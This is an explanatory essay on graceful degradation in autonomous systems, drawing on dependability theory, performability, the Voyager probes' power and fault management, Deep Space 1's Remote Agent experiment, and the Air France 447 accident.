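# Graceful degradation of autonomous systems under scarce resources and unforeseen constraints

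## What graceful degradation means for a system that pursues goals

A system degrades gracefully if it loses performance gradually as its resources or conditions get worse, while still serving its most important goals. For example, a video service may send a blurrier picture over a weak connection, and a building on emergency power may dim its lights and slow its lifts. The opposite is a brittle system, which works well in the conditions its makers expected and fails suddenly just outside them.

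The difference matters most for autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose their own actions to pursue given goals without step-by-step human direction. When a spacecraft or a driverless car runs short of a resource, there may be nobody close enough or quick enough to decide what it should stop doing. A resource here is anything the system uses up or depends on, such as power, time, computation, money, working parts, data or human help.

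Computer engineers have used the term since at least the 1970s. In a 1975 paper listed in ResiliNets' online bibliography *Performability*, B. R. Borgerson and R. F. Freitas modelled the ways a "gracefully degrading" computer called PRIME could crash. One of the four causes they identified was simply running out of resources.

### Slopes and cliffs

Two hypothetical survey robots respond differently as their power falls. The first loses performance gradually. It maps nine-tenths of its usual area on 80% of normal power and half on 40%. On 10% it maps nothing but still transmits its position. The second maps its full area until power falls to 60%, then switches off. Between full power and 60%, the second robot performs better, so a buyer who tests both under normal conditions will prefer the brittle one.

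People often confuse graceful degradation with fault tolerance, which aims to maintain full performance when parts break. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which refined and expanded a standard vocabulary that a joint committee of computer engineers began developing in 1980, distinguishes faults from failures. A fault is the cause of an error in the system's state, such as a defect or broken part. A failure occurs when the system stops delivering the service it should. Fault tolerance means avoiding failures despite faults, usually by including more parts than the job needs so that others can take over. For example, three computers can work out the same answer and vote. If one breaks, the other two outvote it and the user notices nothing. If a second breaks, the vote may no longer settle which answer is right, so the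 system can still fail suddenly, though only after more faults than it could otherwise withstand.

Designers can make a system's decline gradual by preparing degraded modes, which are reduced ways of operating that the system enters after a fault or shortage. Avižienis and colleagues give slow service, limited service and emergency service as examples, and they call the event that puts a system into such a mode a partial failure. The order of the losses matters too. A car should lose its air conditioning before any of its steering or braking, because losing a tenth of all three together would be gradual but unsafe.

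A system can also lack relevant experience. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021), a survey of machine learning for vision, describes graceful degradation as limiting the drop in a model's performance as its input moves away from its training data. Errors on unfamiliar images are unavoidable, but Dymond worries that image classifiers tend to make them with high confidence, so the operator gets no sign that performance has dropped sharply. In one of the survey's hypothetical examples, a drone mapping disaster areas encounters a scene unlike its training images. It could report low confidence and ask for a human to catalogue the area, or it could give a coarser answer, such as that the land is under water but its type is unknown.

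*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse in performance when events push a system past its boundaries. Woods argues that these boundaries move and that the people responsible for the system tend to place them too far out. The warning sign is saturation, the share of a system's room for manoeuvre that current demands have already used up. Woods prefers the term "graceful extensibility", the capacity to stretch past the boundary by bringing in new resources, responses and priorities, as a hospital emergency department does after a mass-casualty event. This is a more demanding standard than graceful degradation because the system must find new means as well as lose the old ones in a good order.

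### What the designers foresaw

Designers settle many of these matters at design time, before a system goes into use. They write a specification, which states in words or code what the system must do and under which assumptions about its environment. Problems that arise at run time, when the system is working, can relate to the specification in quite different ways.

The easiest case is a foreseen shortage. Designers can estimate how fast a battery will drain, so they can decide years ahead which instrument to turn off first.

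A fault of a foreseen kind is harder to handle because nobody knows when it will occur or which part it will affect. But the designers know the class of fault, so they can install a spare or write a degraded mode for it. Most dependability engineering deals with faults of this kind. In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, a dependability specification sets how often and how badly a system may fail "for specified classes of faults and a given use environment". It does not cover other classes of fault or other environments.

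A system can also meet a condition that nobody specified, even when every part is working as its makers intended. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this in their definition of failure, under which a service can fail because it breaks the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Woods distinguishes events that are merely very rare from "model surprises", which are events beyond the boundary that the designers' model of the world left out. The simultaneous loss of two engines is rare, but a designer can include it in the model and prepare for it. A common event can still be a surprise if the model omits it. Dymond similarly separates known unknowns, where the developers can say in advance what type of unfamiliar data will turn up, from unknown unknowns, where they cannot.

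The line between foreseen and unforeseen constraints is not perfectly sharp. A designer who writes "obstacle in the road" has covered fallen trees, parked lorries and many things that never came to mind. How many unforeseen problems a broad category can cover is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between machines.

### Holding a state and finishing a task

A thermostat's only task is to hold a room near a set temperature. If someone opens a window, an engineer can judge the thermostat by how far the temperature strays and how quickly it comes back. Many measures of resilience similarly compare a system's performance after a disturbance with its baseline from before, and give a higher score if the system returns to that baseline.

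In *Resilience for Goal-Based Agents* (2023), Leaf, Adams and colleagues pointed out that this pattern fits maintenance goals, where a system must keep something as it is, but fits achievement goals badly. Their example is an autonomous vehicle driving home through mountains after a delivery. A boulder blocks the road, so it looks for a way across open country. The slope is too steep, so it drops its empty containers. It sinks into sand, lets air out of its tyres to get a grip, and then has to steer differently on hard ground because the tyres are soft. It gets home without recovering its planned route, its containers or its normal handling. Measured against its starting condition, it has only got worse, but it has achieved its goal.

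Their definition therefore refers to the goal alone. An agent is resilient to a disturbance δ if

P(goal reached within time t | starting state, δ) ≥ θ,

where t is the deadline and θ is the lowest probability of success that the user will accept. The same robot may be resilient to a new obstacle and not to a noisy sensor, or resilient with an hour to spare and not with ten minutes.

A simulation in the same paper shows how a flexible program can be less efficient. A robot has to leave a maze that has two exits. Roadblocks may close the direct way to one or both exits, and a door elsewhere may open. Leaf and colleagues compared two programs, each with a memory of only ten slots. The planner works out the shortest route on its map before it moves, and every step of the route takes up a slot. The explorer sets off without planning a route and uses slots only for the junctions it passes, so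 that it can back out of dead ends. Seven combinations of roadblocks and door leave a way out. The planner succeeds in six of them and is generally faster. In the seventh, with both direct ways closed and the door open, it runs out of slots before it finds the way round and never leaves the maze. The explorer takes 10 steps when its preferred exit is clear, 25 when it has to use the other exit, and 31 in the case where the planner fails. In all three of the paper's case studies, the resilient programs could use many different paths but often missed the best one when nothing went wrong.

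So far, the goal has stayed fixed while the route to it changed. An agent short of resources can also lower its target, for example by delivering half the load, or drop a lesser goal to save the main one. Leaf and colleagues list a change of goal as a type of disturbance, which they call "transformation", but leave it outside the scope of their paper. It is close to central to graceful degradation, because a system that is not allowed to change its goals can only succeed or fail at them. Once every route is closed, it cannot give up part of what it was meant to do in order to achieve the rest.

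### Counting partial service

A system that gives up some of its goals can still deliver part of what its users wanted, but the usual measures reflect partial service poorly. Reliability is the continuity of correct service. An engineer sets a threshold, and a system that falls below it has failed. Meyer (1992), in *Performability*, illustrates the problem with a telephone exchange. One engineer measures performance as the fraction of calls that get through, assuming that all the equipment works. Another measures reliability as the chance that this fraction never falls below the acceptable minimum. If some equipment breaks and fewer calls get through, but still more than the minimum, neither measurement reflects the loss.

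John Meyer, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, published a remedy in 1978 and refined it in 1980 under the name performability. Let Y be what the system accomplishes over some period of use, on a scale with as many levels as the engineer likes. Performability is then the probability of ending up in any chosen set L of those levels:

Perf(L) = P(Y ∈ L).

With only two levels, up and down, this reduces to ordinary reliability.

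Measuring the extra levels of service can change how two systems compare. Suppose System A gives full service 95% of the time and none for the remaining 5%, while System B gives full service 90% of the time, half service 9% and none 1%. If only full service counts, A scores 95 and B scores 90. If half service counts as half, A still scores 95, but B rises to 94.5 (90 plus half of 9). B also spends only a fifth as much time completely out of service. In Meyer's terms, the probability of getting at least half service at a given moment is 95% for A and 99% for B.

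Whether A or B is better depends on how much half service is worth, which Meyer deliberately left out of the definition of performability. Early versions assigned a worth to every level of service, but late in 1976 he and his colleagues separated the two, so that performability gives the probabilities and the user supplies the values. B has the higher average if half service is worth more than five-ninths of full service. B can also be better if a complete stop does harm of its own. A penalty for each hour of stoppage equal to an eighth of the value of an hour's full service makes the two systems equal, and a larger penalty favours B. A may be the right choice for a vending machine, but it almost certainly is not for an aircraft.

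The idea started with aircraft. Meyer wanted to evaluate flight-control computers that two laboratories were developing for NASA. If faults reduced their computing capacity, these computers were meant to drop tasks, starting with the least critical. So engineers in the 1970s were already planning for computers to degrade gracefully, presumably using a ranking of tasks that people had drawn up beforehand.

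### The charge of 2013

Four decades later a group of AI researchers declared that approach a dead end for autonomous machines. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a technical report by thirteen authors in Iceland, Italy, Spain and Switzerland, named four abilities that present-day engineering methods leave "both unaddressed and unaddressable". The group repeated the charge almost word for word in a conference paper of 2014. In plain words, the abilities are these:

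1. Working effectively in surroundings that the makers know only in part at design time.
2. Reconsidering what it means to fulfil the mission when unexpected constraints or other unforeseen changes arise.
3. Working effectively in surroundings of great complexity.
4. Degrading gracefully, so that the system keeps striving for its main goals when resources run short or when other obstacles, expected or not, get in the way.

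The last item is broad. It takes in foreseen shortages and foreseen faults along with the conditions nobody specified.

Engineers fit together a system, an environment and a mission to meet requirements fixed in advance. Nivel and colleagues grant that this works as long as the environment and the ways of carrying out the mission are well defined. But environments drift away from their first description, and some are too complex for anyone to describe in full. If people write all of a machine's code before it leaves the laboratory, its responses cover only situations that someone thought of. In a world that can enter states nobody has ever observed, the machine will sooner or later need a response that its code doesn't contain.

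Scarcity makes this worse. In a conventional real-time control system, the designers list the jobs and inputs beforehand and prove that the processor has time for every job. The machines that Nivel and colleagues have in mind will usually lack the time and knowledge to do everything they should. They must postpone some jobs and abandon others, according to each job's urgency, its contribution to the system's goals and the resources that remain. Nivel and colleagues think the machine has to estimate these from its own experience, because the designers could not have known the figures. They also think that, across the whole mission, a system short of resources should concentrate on its most important objectives and postpone or discard the rest. The designers still supply the top-level goals and constraints, however, and the machine must never be able to rewrite the part of itself that manages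 them.

Kristinn Thórisson, one of the two lead authors, came to this view through his earlier work, which he discussed in an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*. He had devised a method for assembling large AI systems from many hand-built components and had used it for the Honda ASIMO humanoid robot, among other projects. When he tried to extend it to machines that would meet new tasks and environments without their designers' help, no redesign worked. He concluded that all methods that "assume a designer outside the system" were "grossly insufficient". The group's alternative was AERA, a program meant to learn its tasks from a small starting set of instructions.

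In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, a plenary lecture to control engineers, Woods dates his own complaints about brittle autonomy to 1987. He says people have kept playing the problem down because they believe the next advance in AI or control theory will remove it. Nivel and Thórisson share his complaint, but they blame a way of building machines and propose another. Woods holds that every system with finite resources has a boundary and will meet events beyond it, and that would also apply to a machine that writes its own code.

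Refuting the charge's two adjectives, "unaddressed" and "unaddressable", also takes different evidence. One working machine that degrades gracefully is enough to refute "unaddressed". "Unaddressable" is a claim about methods, so refuting it requires such a machine to be built by ordinary engineering, with people deciding at design time what it should give up, or at least how it should choose.

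## How the Voyager probes and Deep Space 1 coped with lost power and parts

The two Voyager probes are working machines that have degraded gracefully. NASA launched both in 1977 on a five-year mission to Jupiter and Saturn. They are still flying 49 years later, beyond the bubble of particles and magnetic fields that the Sun creates, on less than half of their original power. They have lost most of their instruments but can still steer, point an antenna at Earth and take measurements. But the onboard computers made few of the choices that kept the probes working, so the Voyagers are a better example of ordinary engineering than of autonomy.

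### Losing four watts a year

Each Voyager probe runs on generators that turn heat from decaying plutonium into electricity. They supplied about 470 watts at launch. The supply now falls by about 4 watts a year, according to *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026), a news release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre that runs the mission. Some of the remaining power must be used to heat the fuel lines, because if they froze, the thrusters would stop working and the probe could no longer keep its antenna pointed at Earth.

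Because the power loss is steady, the team foresaw it and planned for it. The first instruments they turned off were mostly ones that were useful only near a planet, since neither probe will visit another. They also turned off Voyager 1's plasma instrument early because it was working poorly, as The Debrief's *Every Day Could Be Our Last* noted. Since 2024, they have turned off two more instruments on each probe to save power, as Engadget's *NASA is shutting down parts of Voyager 1 and 2* and NASA (2026) reported.

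| Date | Probe | Instrument switched off | Instruments left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Voyager 2 | Plasma science | 4 |
| February 2025 | Voyager 1 | Cosmic rays | 3 |
| March 2025 | Voyager 2 | Low-energy charged particles | 3 |
| April 2026 | Voyager 1 | Low-energy charged particles | 2 |

The mission's scientists and engineers agreed on this order years before they needed it. NASA describes their aim as continuing science that no other spacecraft can do. Each shut-off saves little power. JPL's *NASA Turns Off Two Voyager Science Instruments to Extend Mission* (2025) reports an estimate that, after the two shut-offs of early 2025, each probe could run for about a year before losing another instrument.

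Heaters are harder to rank than instruments, because nobody can be sure how cold a part can get before it breaks. In 2019 engineers switched off the heater for Voyager 2's cosmic-ray instrument, and the instrument kept working at colder temperatures than they had ever tested it at.

On 27 February 2026, Voyager 1's power dropped unexpectedly during a routine roll. Another drop could have triggered the probe's automatic low-voltage protection, so on 17 April the team sent the command to switch off the charged-particle instrument, which was next on the planned shutdown list. They left on a half-watt motor that turns its sensor, to improve the chances of reviving the instrument if they ever found spare power.

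### What the probes do for themselves

The automatic protection that worried the team is one of a set of responses, called fault protection, that engineers programmed into the onboard computers. Nearly every spacecraft has something similar.

The spacecraft's computers first detect faults by comparing readings, such as the supply voltage, with limits set by engineers. If something looks wrong, they try to isolate the fault by switching from the suspect part to a backup. They can also shed load, which means switching off equipment the craft can survive without. The craft may then enter safe mode, which JPL's *Engineers Investigating NASA’s Voyager 1 Telemetry Data* defines as a state in which the craft carries out only essential operations. It keeps its antenna pointed at Earth, or turns it back there, and waits for instructions.

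Voyager 1 went through part of this sequence in October 2026. Its radio signal disappeared for two days and returned before the team had sent any commands to fix the problem. Engineers have established that one group of thrusters went offline and the backup group came on, but they are still investigating why JPL lost contact.

Waiting is usually safe for a probe coasting through empty space, though it may not be for a car that stops in traffic. It is also the only sensible response to many faults, because the probe cannot work out what to do next and has to rely on people on Earth who can. Since November 2026 a radio signal has taken a full day to reach Voyager 1, so a question and its answer take two days.

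Fault protection can disrupt a mission even as it protects the spacecraft. In October 2024, for example, Voyager 1 unexpectedly turned off its main radio transmitter and turned on a much weaker one. NASA explained that at Voyager 1's distance, the weaker signal kept the team from downloading scientific data or information about the probe's condition. The team had to reactivate the main transmitter the following month.

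In 2026, the team switched off one instrument to avoid triggering an automatic low-voltage response. That response would have shut down components less selectively, and the team would then have faced a long recovery with its own risks. Acting first let the team choose what to lose.

Fault protection can also miss a problem, because it responds only to the kinds of trouble that engineers programmed it to detect. In 2022 Voyager 1 began sending invalid readings about the system that controls which way it points. The antenna still seemed to be pointing at Earth and the signal was as strong as ever, so nothing triggered safe mode.

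### Repairs from Earth

In 2023 Voyager 2 was about to have another instrument shut off. Its engineers found unused power in a reserve set aside for a voltage regulator, a circuit that protects the instruments from swings in the supply. The voltage had stayed fairly stable for 45 years, so the team used the reserve to run the instruments and monitored the voltage from Earth. They hoped to delay the next shutdown until 2026, but they turned off the plasma instrument in October 2024.

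Nothing had broken. The designers had decided in the 1970s that protecting the instruments was worth a few watts, and their successors reversed that decision. This is close to the second ability on Nivel and colleagues' list, reconsidering what it means to fulfil the mission, but people did it rather than the spacecraft.

A harder problem began on 14 November 2023, when Voyager 1 stopped sending usable data. NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* reported that the probe was still receiving and carrying out commands. Engineers suspected the flight data subsystem, one of three onboard computers, which packages scientific and engineering readings for transmission. The fault had therefore cut off the data engineers would normally have used to diagnose it.

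The team found its first clue on 3 March 2024, when it noticed that one section of the unreadable stream looked different from the rest (NASA, 2024). An engineer with the Deep Space Network, the large antennas NASA uses to talk to distant spacecraft, decoded the section. FOX Weather's *NASA engineers have renewed hope to fix hobbled Voyager 1* reported that it was a copy of the computer's entire memory. The team could compare it with a copy from before the fault.

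One failed chip had corrupted about 3% of the memory, according to Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026). No single free space was big enough to hold the affected code. Engineers cut the code into sections, stored them wherever there was room, and altered the program so that the sections would still work together, as Exame's *Voyager 1 chega a um dia-luz da Terra* (2026) explains. Readable engineering data arrived on 20 April. By mid-June all four of the instruments then in use were returning data, according to a NASA release reposted in Pearlman's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (2024).

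As far as anyone has reported, the designers had no degraded mode for this fault. But they had provided a computer that engineers could reprogram by radio and some spare memory, which let later engineers improvise when a chip failed in 2023.

The most recent large repair was an equipment exchange that the team nicknamed the "Big Bang". On each probe, the team turned off three devices and turned on three that use less power. All six help to keep the probe warm, so the team had to switch them all at once to save power without letting any part get too cold. They tried the exchange first on Voyager 2, which was closer and had slightly more power to spare. Without the exchange, Voyager 2 would have lost an instrument before the end of 2026. NASA expects the savings to keep the probe's three remaining instruments running for at least another year. The team repeated the exchange on Voyager 1 in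 early September, avoiding a shut-off that might have come as early as summer 2027.

On 14 November 2026, Voyager 1's team learned that the probe had stopped sending both scientific and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). The plain radio wave that normally carries the data still arrives. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reported that engineers can tell from this that the pointing computer and the transmitter are working, and that they suspect the computer that packages the data. They are also checking whether the problem is linked to the loss of contact in October. It had not improved by NASA's update of 27 November, according to Tangermann's *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026).

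Whether Voyager degrades gracefully depends on what counts as part of the system. The probe can swap parts, shed load and wait on its own. Its engineers can also give up an old safety margin, rewrite damaged software and decide which measurements matter most. Together, the probe and its engineers come close to what Woods means by graceful extensibility, because they keep finding new means when the old ones run out. But Nivel and colleagues were writing about machines that have to manage without their makers, so only the probe's own abilities are relevant to their purpose.

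### Remote Agent, 1999

NASA launched Deep Space 1, a small spacecraft, in October 1998 to test a dozen new technologies. One was Remote Agent, a set of programs that attempted to move some of the engineers' work on board. It controlled parts of the craft during two test runs between 17 and 21 May 1999, about 96 million kilometres from Earth.

Operators usually control a spacecraft by sending it a detailed sequence of timed commands. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) explain in *Remote Agent Experiment* that Remote Agent took goals instead. Its standing instructions for the flight contained just two goals: to spend an hour a day working out the craft's position, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Three programs turned such goals into action.

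The planner worked out what the craft had to do and when. For example, Deep Space 1 had to photograph asteroids to determine its position. The planner's model of the spacecraft included the rule that the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner scheduled the pictures and, if necessary, a turn beforehand. It searched through possible schedules until it found one that met all the constraints.

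The executive carried out the plan by breaking each task into smaller steps, sending the commands one at a time, and checking that the craft was in the state the plan required. If a device was supposed to stay on for an hour but shut off after ten minutes, the executive would send the commands needed to turn it back on.

The third program, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. Its model of each component described the component's possible states, including broken ones, and the sensor readings expected in each. Livingstone used the executive's commands and the actual sensor readings to rule out combinations of states that did not fit. Suppose the executive had turned a device on and the device was returning data, but a sensor indicated that it was off. Livingstone could rule out a dead device, which would not return data, and diagnose a broken sensor.

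After diagnosing a fault, Livingstone used the same models to look for a repair that would let the plan continue. If it found none, the executive put the craft into a safe, idle state and requested a new plan from the planner. The engineers also wanted to show that the planner could reject low-priority goals it could not achieve. In this form of graceful degradation, people supply the goals, and the software selects at run time which ones to drop.

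The tests included four simulated faults. On 17 May the camera appeared to be stuck on. This left less power for other tasks, so Remote Agent made and carried out a new plan that fit the reduced supply, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*. On 21 May an electronics unit appeared to fail, and the software reactivated it. Then a sensor gave a false reading, and Remote Agent correctly identified the sensor as the problem and left the device alone. The last fault was a thruster stuck off, and the software switched to a different set of thrusters, as the trade journalist John McHale reported.

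Voyager's fault protection also swaps thrusters. Bernard and colleagues argued that Remote Agent's behaviour was not different in kind from conventional fault protection, since both respond to the current state of the craft without a direct command from an operator. But Voyager's engineers linked a particular response to a particular symptom, whereas Remote Agent's engineers described how the parts worked and left general-purpose search programs to assemble a response. This lets the software handle combinations of faults and goals that nobody had listed. The camera fault shows the advantage best, because the right response depended on everything else the craft was due to do that day.

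This is fairly good evidence against the word "unaddressed", and it predates the charge by 14 years. But it comes from a short trial in which engineers chose the simulated faults and Remote Agent controlled only some of the craft's equipment. It is weaker evidence against "unaddressable", because Remote Agent relied on models that people wrote at design time, and these included only certain states for each component. It could find a new response to a known type of fault, but there is no sign that it could have recognised a type missing from its models.

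### The bug that stopped it

A real fault in Remote Agent itself interrupted the experiment. The software had taken control at 11:04 on Monday morning, California time, and by 7:00 on Tuesday it had met 70% of the test objectives. It then failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule, the first sign of trouble, according to Space Daily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). The executive had stopped issuing commands, although the planner, Livingstone and the spacecraft were healthy.

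The executive ran many tasks at once, and two of them had deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, traces the deadlock to a missing "critical section", a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. Without it, a rare coincidence of timing could cause the deadlock.

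The same researchers had found an error of exactly this form in another part of the executive two years earlier. A monitoring task there was supposed to sleep until something changed. Before going to sleep, it checked a counter to see whether anything had changed since it last woke. If another task reported a change between the check and the sleep, the report had no effect, because the monitor had already finished checking but was not yet asleep to be woken. It would then go to sleep and miss the problem it was meant to catch.

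They had found it with a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events in a simplified model of the software. Writing the model took about 12 working weeks, and checking it took one more. They had not modelled the part that failed in flight.

Ordinary testing had missed the bug too. The team had found between 100 and 200 other bugs over 18 months, mostly on fast, simplified simulators, but this one did not appear in more than 300 hours of tests on JPL's flight-system testbed. In space, it appeared in less than a day. Havelund and colleagues say that the tests had not anticipated the conditions in which it occurred, but 300 hours would have been weak evidence even if the testbed had matched the flight perfectly. If a bug appears at random at a constant average rate, 300 hours without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 100 hours. At that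 rate, the bug still has an 18% chance of appearing in a 20-hour run.

More hours on the testbed would have helped, but only slowly. The number of possible timings grows quickly with the number of tasks running at once, and software that plans for itself can also put those tasks in orders nobody has tried. A model checker covers all the timings in its model, but the model leaves out much of the real program.

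The deadlock did little harm to the spacecraft. The designers had included a "safety net" that let either the ground team or the craft's ordinary fault protection disable Remote Agent with a single command. The team gathered information through the part of the executive that still responded, then stopped the experiment. They had found the error in the code by late Tuesday afternoon.

They also wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and they thought the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. The team instead gave Remote Agent a new six-hour set of goals, and on Friday it met the remaining 30% of the objectives with the bug still in place. Space Daily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* credits the quick second attempt partly to how easily the team could write new goals. Remote Agent could replan around a stuck camera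 by itself, but after the deadlock it needed people on Earth to find the cause, judge the risk and decide what was still worth doing.

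## Air France Flight 447 and the limits of planned fallback modes

Deep Space 1 could wait while people on Earth worked out why its software had stopped, but an airliner's pilots must take over as soon as the autopilot disconnects. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its speed readings for about a minute. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

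Airbus had foreseen this fault and had given the aircraft a degraded mode and the pilots a written procedure, whereas Nivel and colleagues worried most about conditions that nobody foresees. The engines and control surfaces worked throughout the flight.

### Calculating the chance of failure

Safety engineers begin by recording how each part of a system can fail, and the causes, effects and likelihood of each failure. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes this method, called failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, which the makers of speed probes use when they seek approval for a new model. The certification rules sort failures into four classes, from minor to catastrophic, and set an acceptable probability for each.

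To build a fault tree, engineers start with the event they want to prevent, such as the loss of all speed readings, and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If any one of several faults would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. If several faults must happen together, they multiply the probabilities, provided the faults are independent.

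Suppose an aircraft has three speed sensors, and each fails once in 1,000 flights. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three on the same flight is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion. That would meet a common target for the flight-critical parts of an airliner, which is at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights.

Now suppose that one sensor failure in a hundred is a common-cause failure, in which something like a storm or a maintenance mistake disables all three sensors at once. The probability of losing all three this way is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 flights. The chance of three independent failures adds almost nothing to that, so the true risk is about 10,000 times the first estimate. A fourth sensor of the same kind would hardly change that risk.

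Three sensors are still much better than one in this example, because losing all three is a hundred times rarer than the failure of a single sensor. But once the shared cause accounts for most complete losses, engineers gain more by removing it, or by adding a sensor that works on a different principle, than by adding more sensors of the same kind.

### The Airbus control laws

The side-stick in an A330 sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A control law is the set of rules that turns the pilot's movements of the stick into movements of those surfaces. Under normal law, the computers also prevent the pilot from pitching or banking too steeply, flying too fast or manoeuvring too sharply for the aircraft's structure.

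They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a maximum, beyond which the wing stalls and lift falls. Under normal law, the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

The computers need good data to enforce these limits. When they lose some of it, they switch to a simpler law with fewer protections. In the table, load factor is the aircraft's lift divided by its weight, which people on board feel as heaviness or lightness.

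| Control law | What the side-stick commands | Protections the pilot loses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor and rate of roll | None |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor and rate of roll | The limit on angle of attack, so the aircraft can stall; speed limits may remain in a weaker form |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor, with direct control of the surfaces that roll the aircraft | Also the limit on bank; in the variant 2B, which follows the loss of all three speed sources, also the speed limits |
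| Direct | The position of every control surface | All the rest, including the limit on load factor |

Under the alternate and direct laws, a spoken stall warning replaces the limit on angle of attack. The laws are levels of service of the kind Meyer's performability was meant to measure, and designers set their order in advance.

The computers normally use the middle of three speed readings, so one bad probe has little effect. If a reading strays too far from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. They change to alternate 2 if those two also disagree, or if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in a second.

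This makes good sense for a computer, which cannot enforce a speed limit without a speed measurement. It is harder on the pilots, who can lose their speed displays, the autopilot and stall protection within seconds, all for the same reason.

### The flight of 1 June 2009

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:00 Universal Time, leaving two co-pilots in charge. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet and approaching a belt of storms near the equator. At about 2:08 the co-pilots turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid storm clouds on their radar.

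Each of the A330's three speed systems relied on a Pitot probe, a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The probes had heaters, but a dense cloud of ice crystals can fill a tube faster than its heater can clear it. The official icing standard covered supercooled water, and only up to 30,000 feet. Airbus had added tests with ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition an aircraft might meet. Ice probably blocked the probes on Flight 447, and all three speed readings dropped within about four seconds of one another.

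The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the control law changed from normal to alternate 2B. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The aircraft began to roll to the right. The co-pilot at the controls corrected the roll with large movements of the stick and raised the nose, which reached 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

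This climb was unnecessary. According to a simulation in the BEA report, if the pilot had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but its altitude would have changed little.

At 2:10:16 the other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds. He read out some of the messages on the screen, noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The co-pilot at the controls lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display was correct again.

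The stall warning had already sounded twice, briefly. At 2:10:51 it began again and continued for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The one at the controls applied full thrust and raised the nose further. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, it was descending at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up, and its angle of attack had passed 40 degrees.

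The stall warning then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. Designers had programmed the warning to ignore the angle-of-attack sensors when all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors are unreliable in slow airflow and could cause false alarms. Flight 447 had stalled so deeply that its measured speeds fell below 60 knots.

When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the stall warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. The pilots never identified the stall, and the recording ended at 2:14:28.

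### Why the pilots did not recover

Air France and Airbus have blamed the pilots, and there is evidence for this, because most crews could evidently manage the same handover from the autopilot. The BEA examined 13 earlier flights on which A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits and, apart from some deliberate descents, within about 1,000 feet of its altitude.

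But they did not manage it by following the safety plan. Under the procedure for unreliable speed, pilots were supposed to turn off the automatic systems and set particular values of pitch and thrust, but the investigators found no sign that any of the 13 crews had done so. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights. In a wider set of reports, many pilots said they had thought such warnings didn't match what the aircraft was doing. These crews generally kept the aircraft steady or descended while the ice cleared. Because the flights landed safely, nobody had treated the plan's repeated failure as a danger.

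The pilots' training helps to explain this. In Air France's simulator exercise, which took place at low altitude, the three speed readings drifted together without setting off any warning messages. The pilots expected the fault and knew what they were supposed to do. On Flight 447, the fault occurred at night and at high altitude, with many messages and alarms. Neither co-pilot had practised flying manually at high altitude, where the margin between a normal angle of attack and the stall warning is only about 1.5 degrees. The simulators could not reproduce a fully developed stall, because their data covered only the range in which the aircraft had flown in tests.

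The cockpit also gave the pilots poor information. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent but displayed no message saying so. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, and gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of guiding bars on the main display, disappeared and came back several times. For ten seconds it was set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and the co-pilot may have followed it. His colleague could not easily see what he was doing with his side-stick, and neither had a display of the angle of attack.

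The handover made each of these problems worse. The autopilot had handled the routine flying, and when it disconnected, the pilots had to fly under an unfamiliar control law just when their instruments were least reliable. The BEA considered it normal for any crew to be surprised by the disconnection. The safety plan relied on the pilots to steady the aircraft first, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. On Flight 447 the pilots failed to steady the aircraft, which made it impossible to diagnose the fault and find the procedure, and the investigators described the safety model as in "common failure mode".

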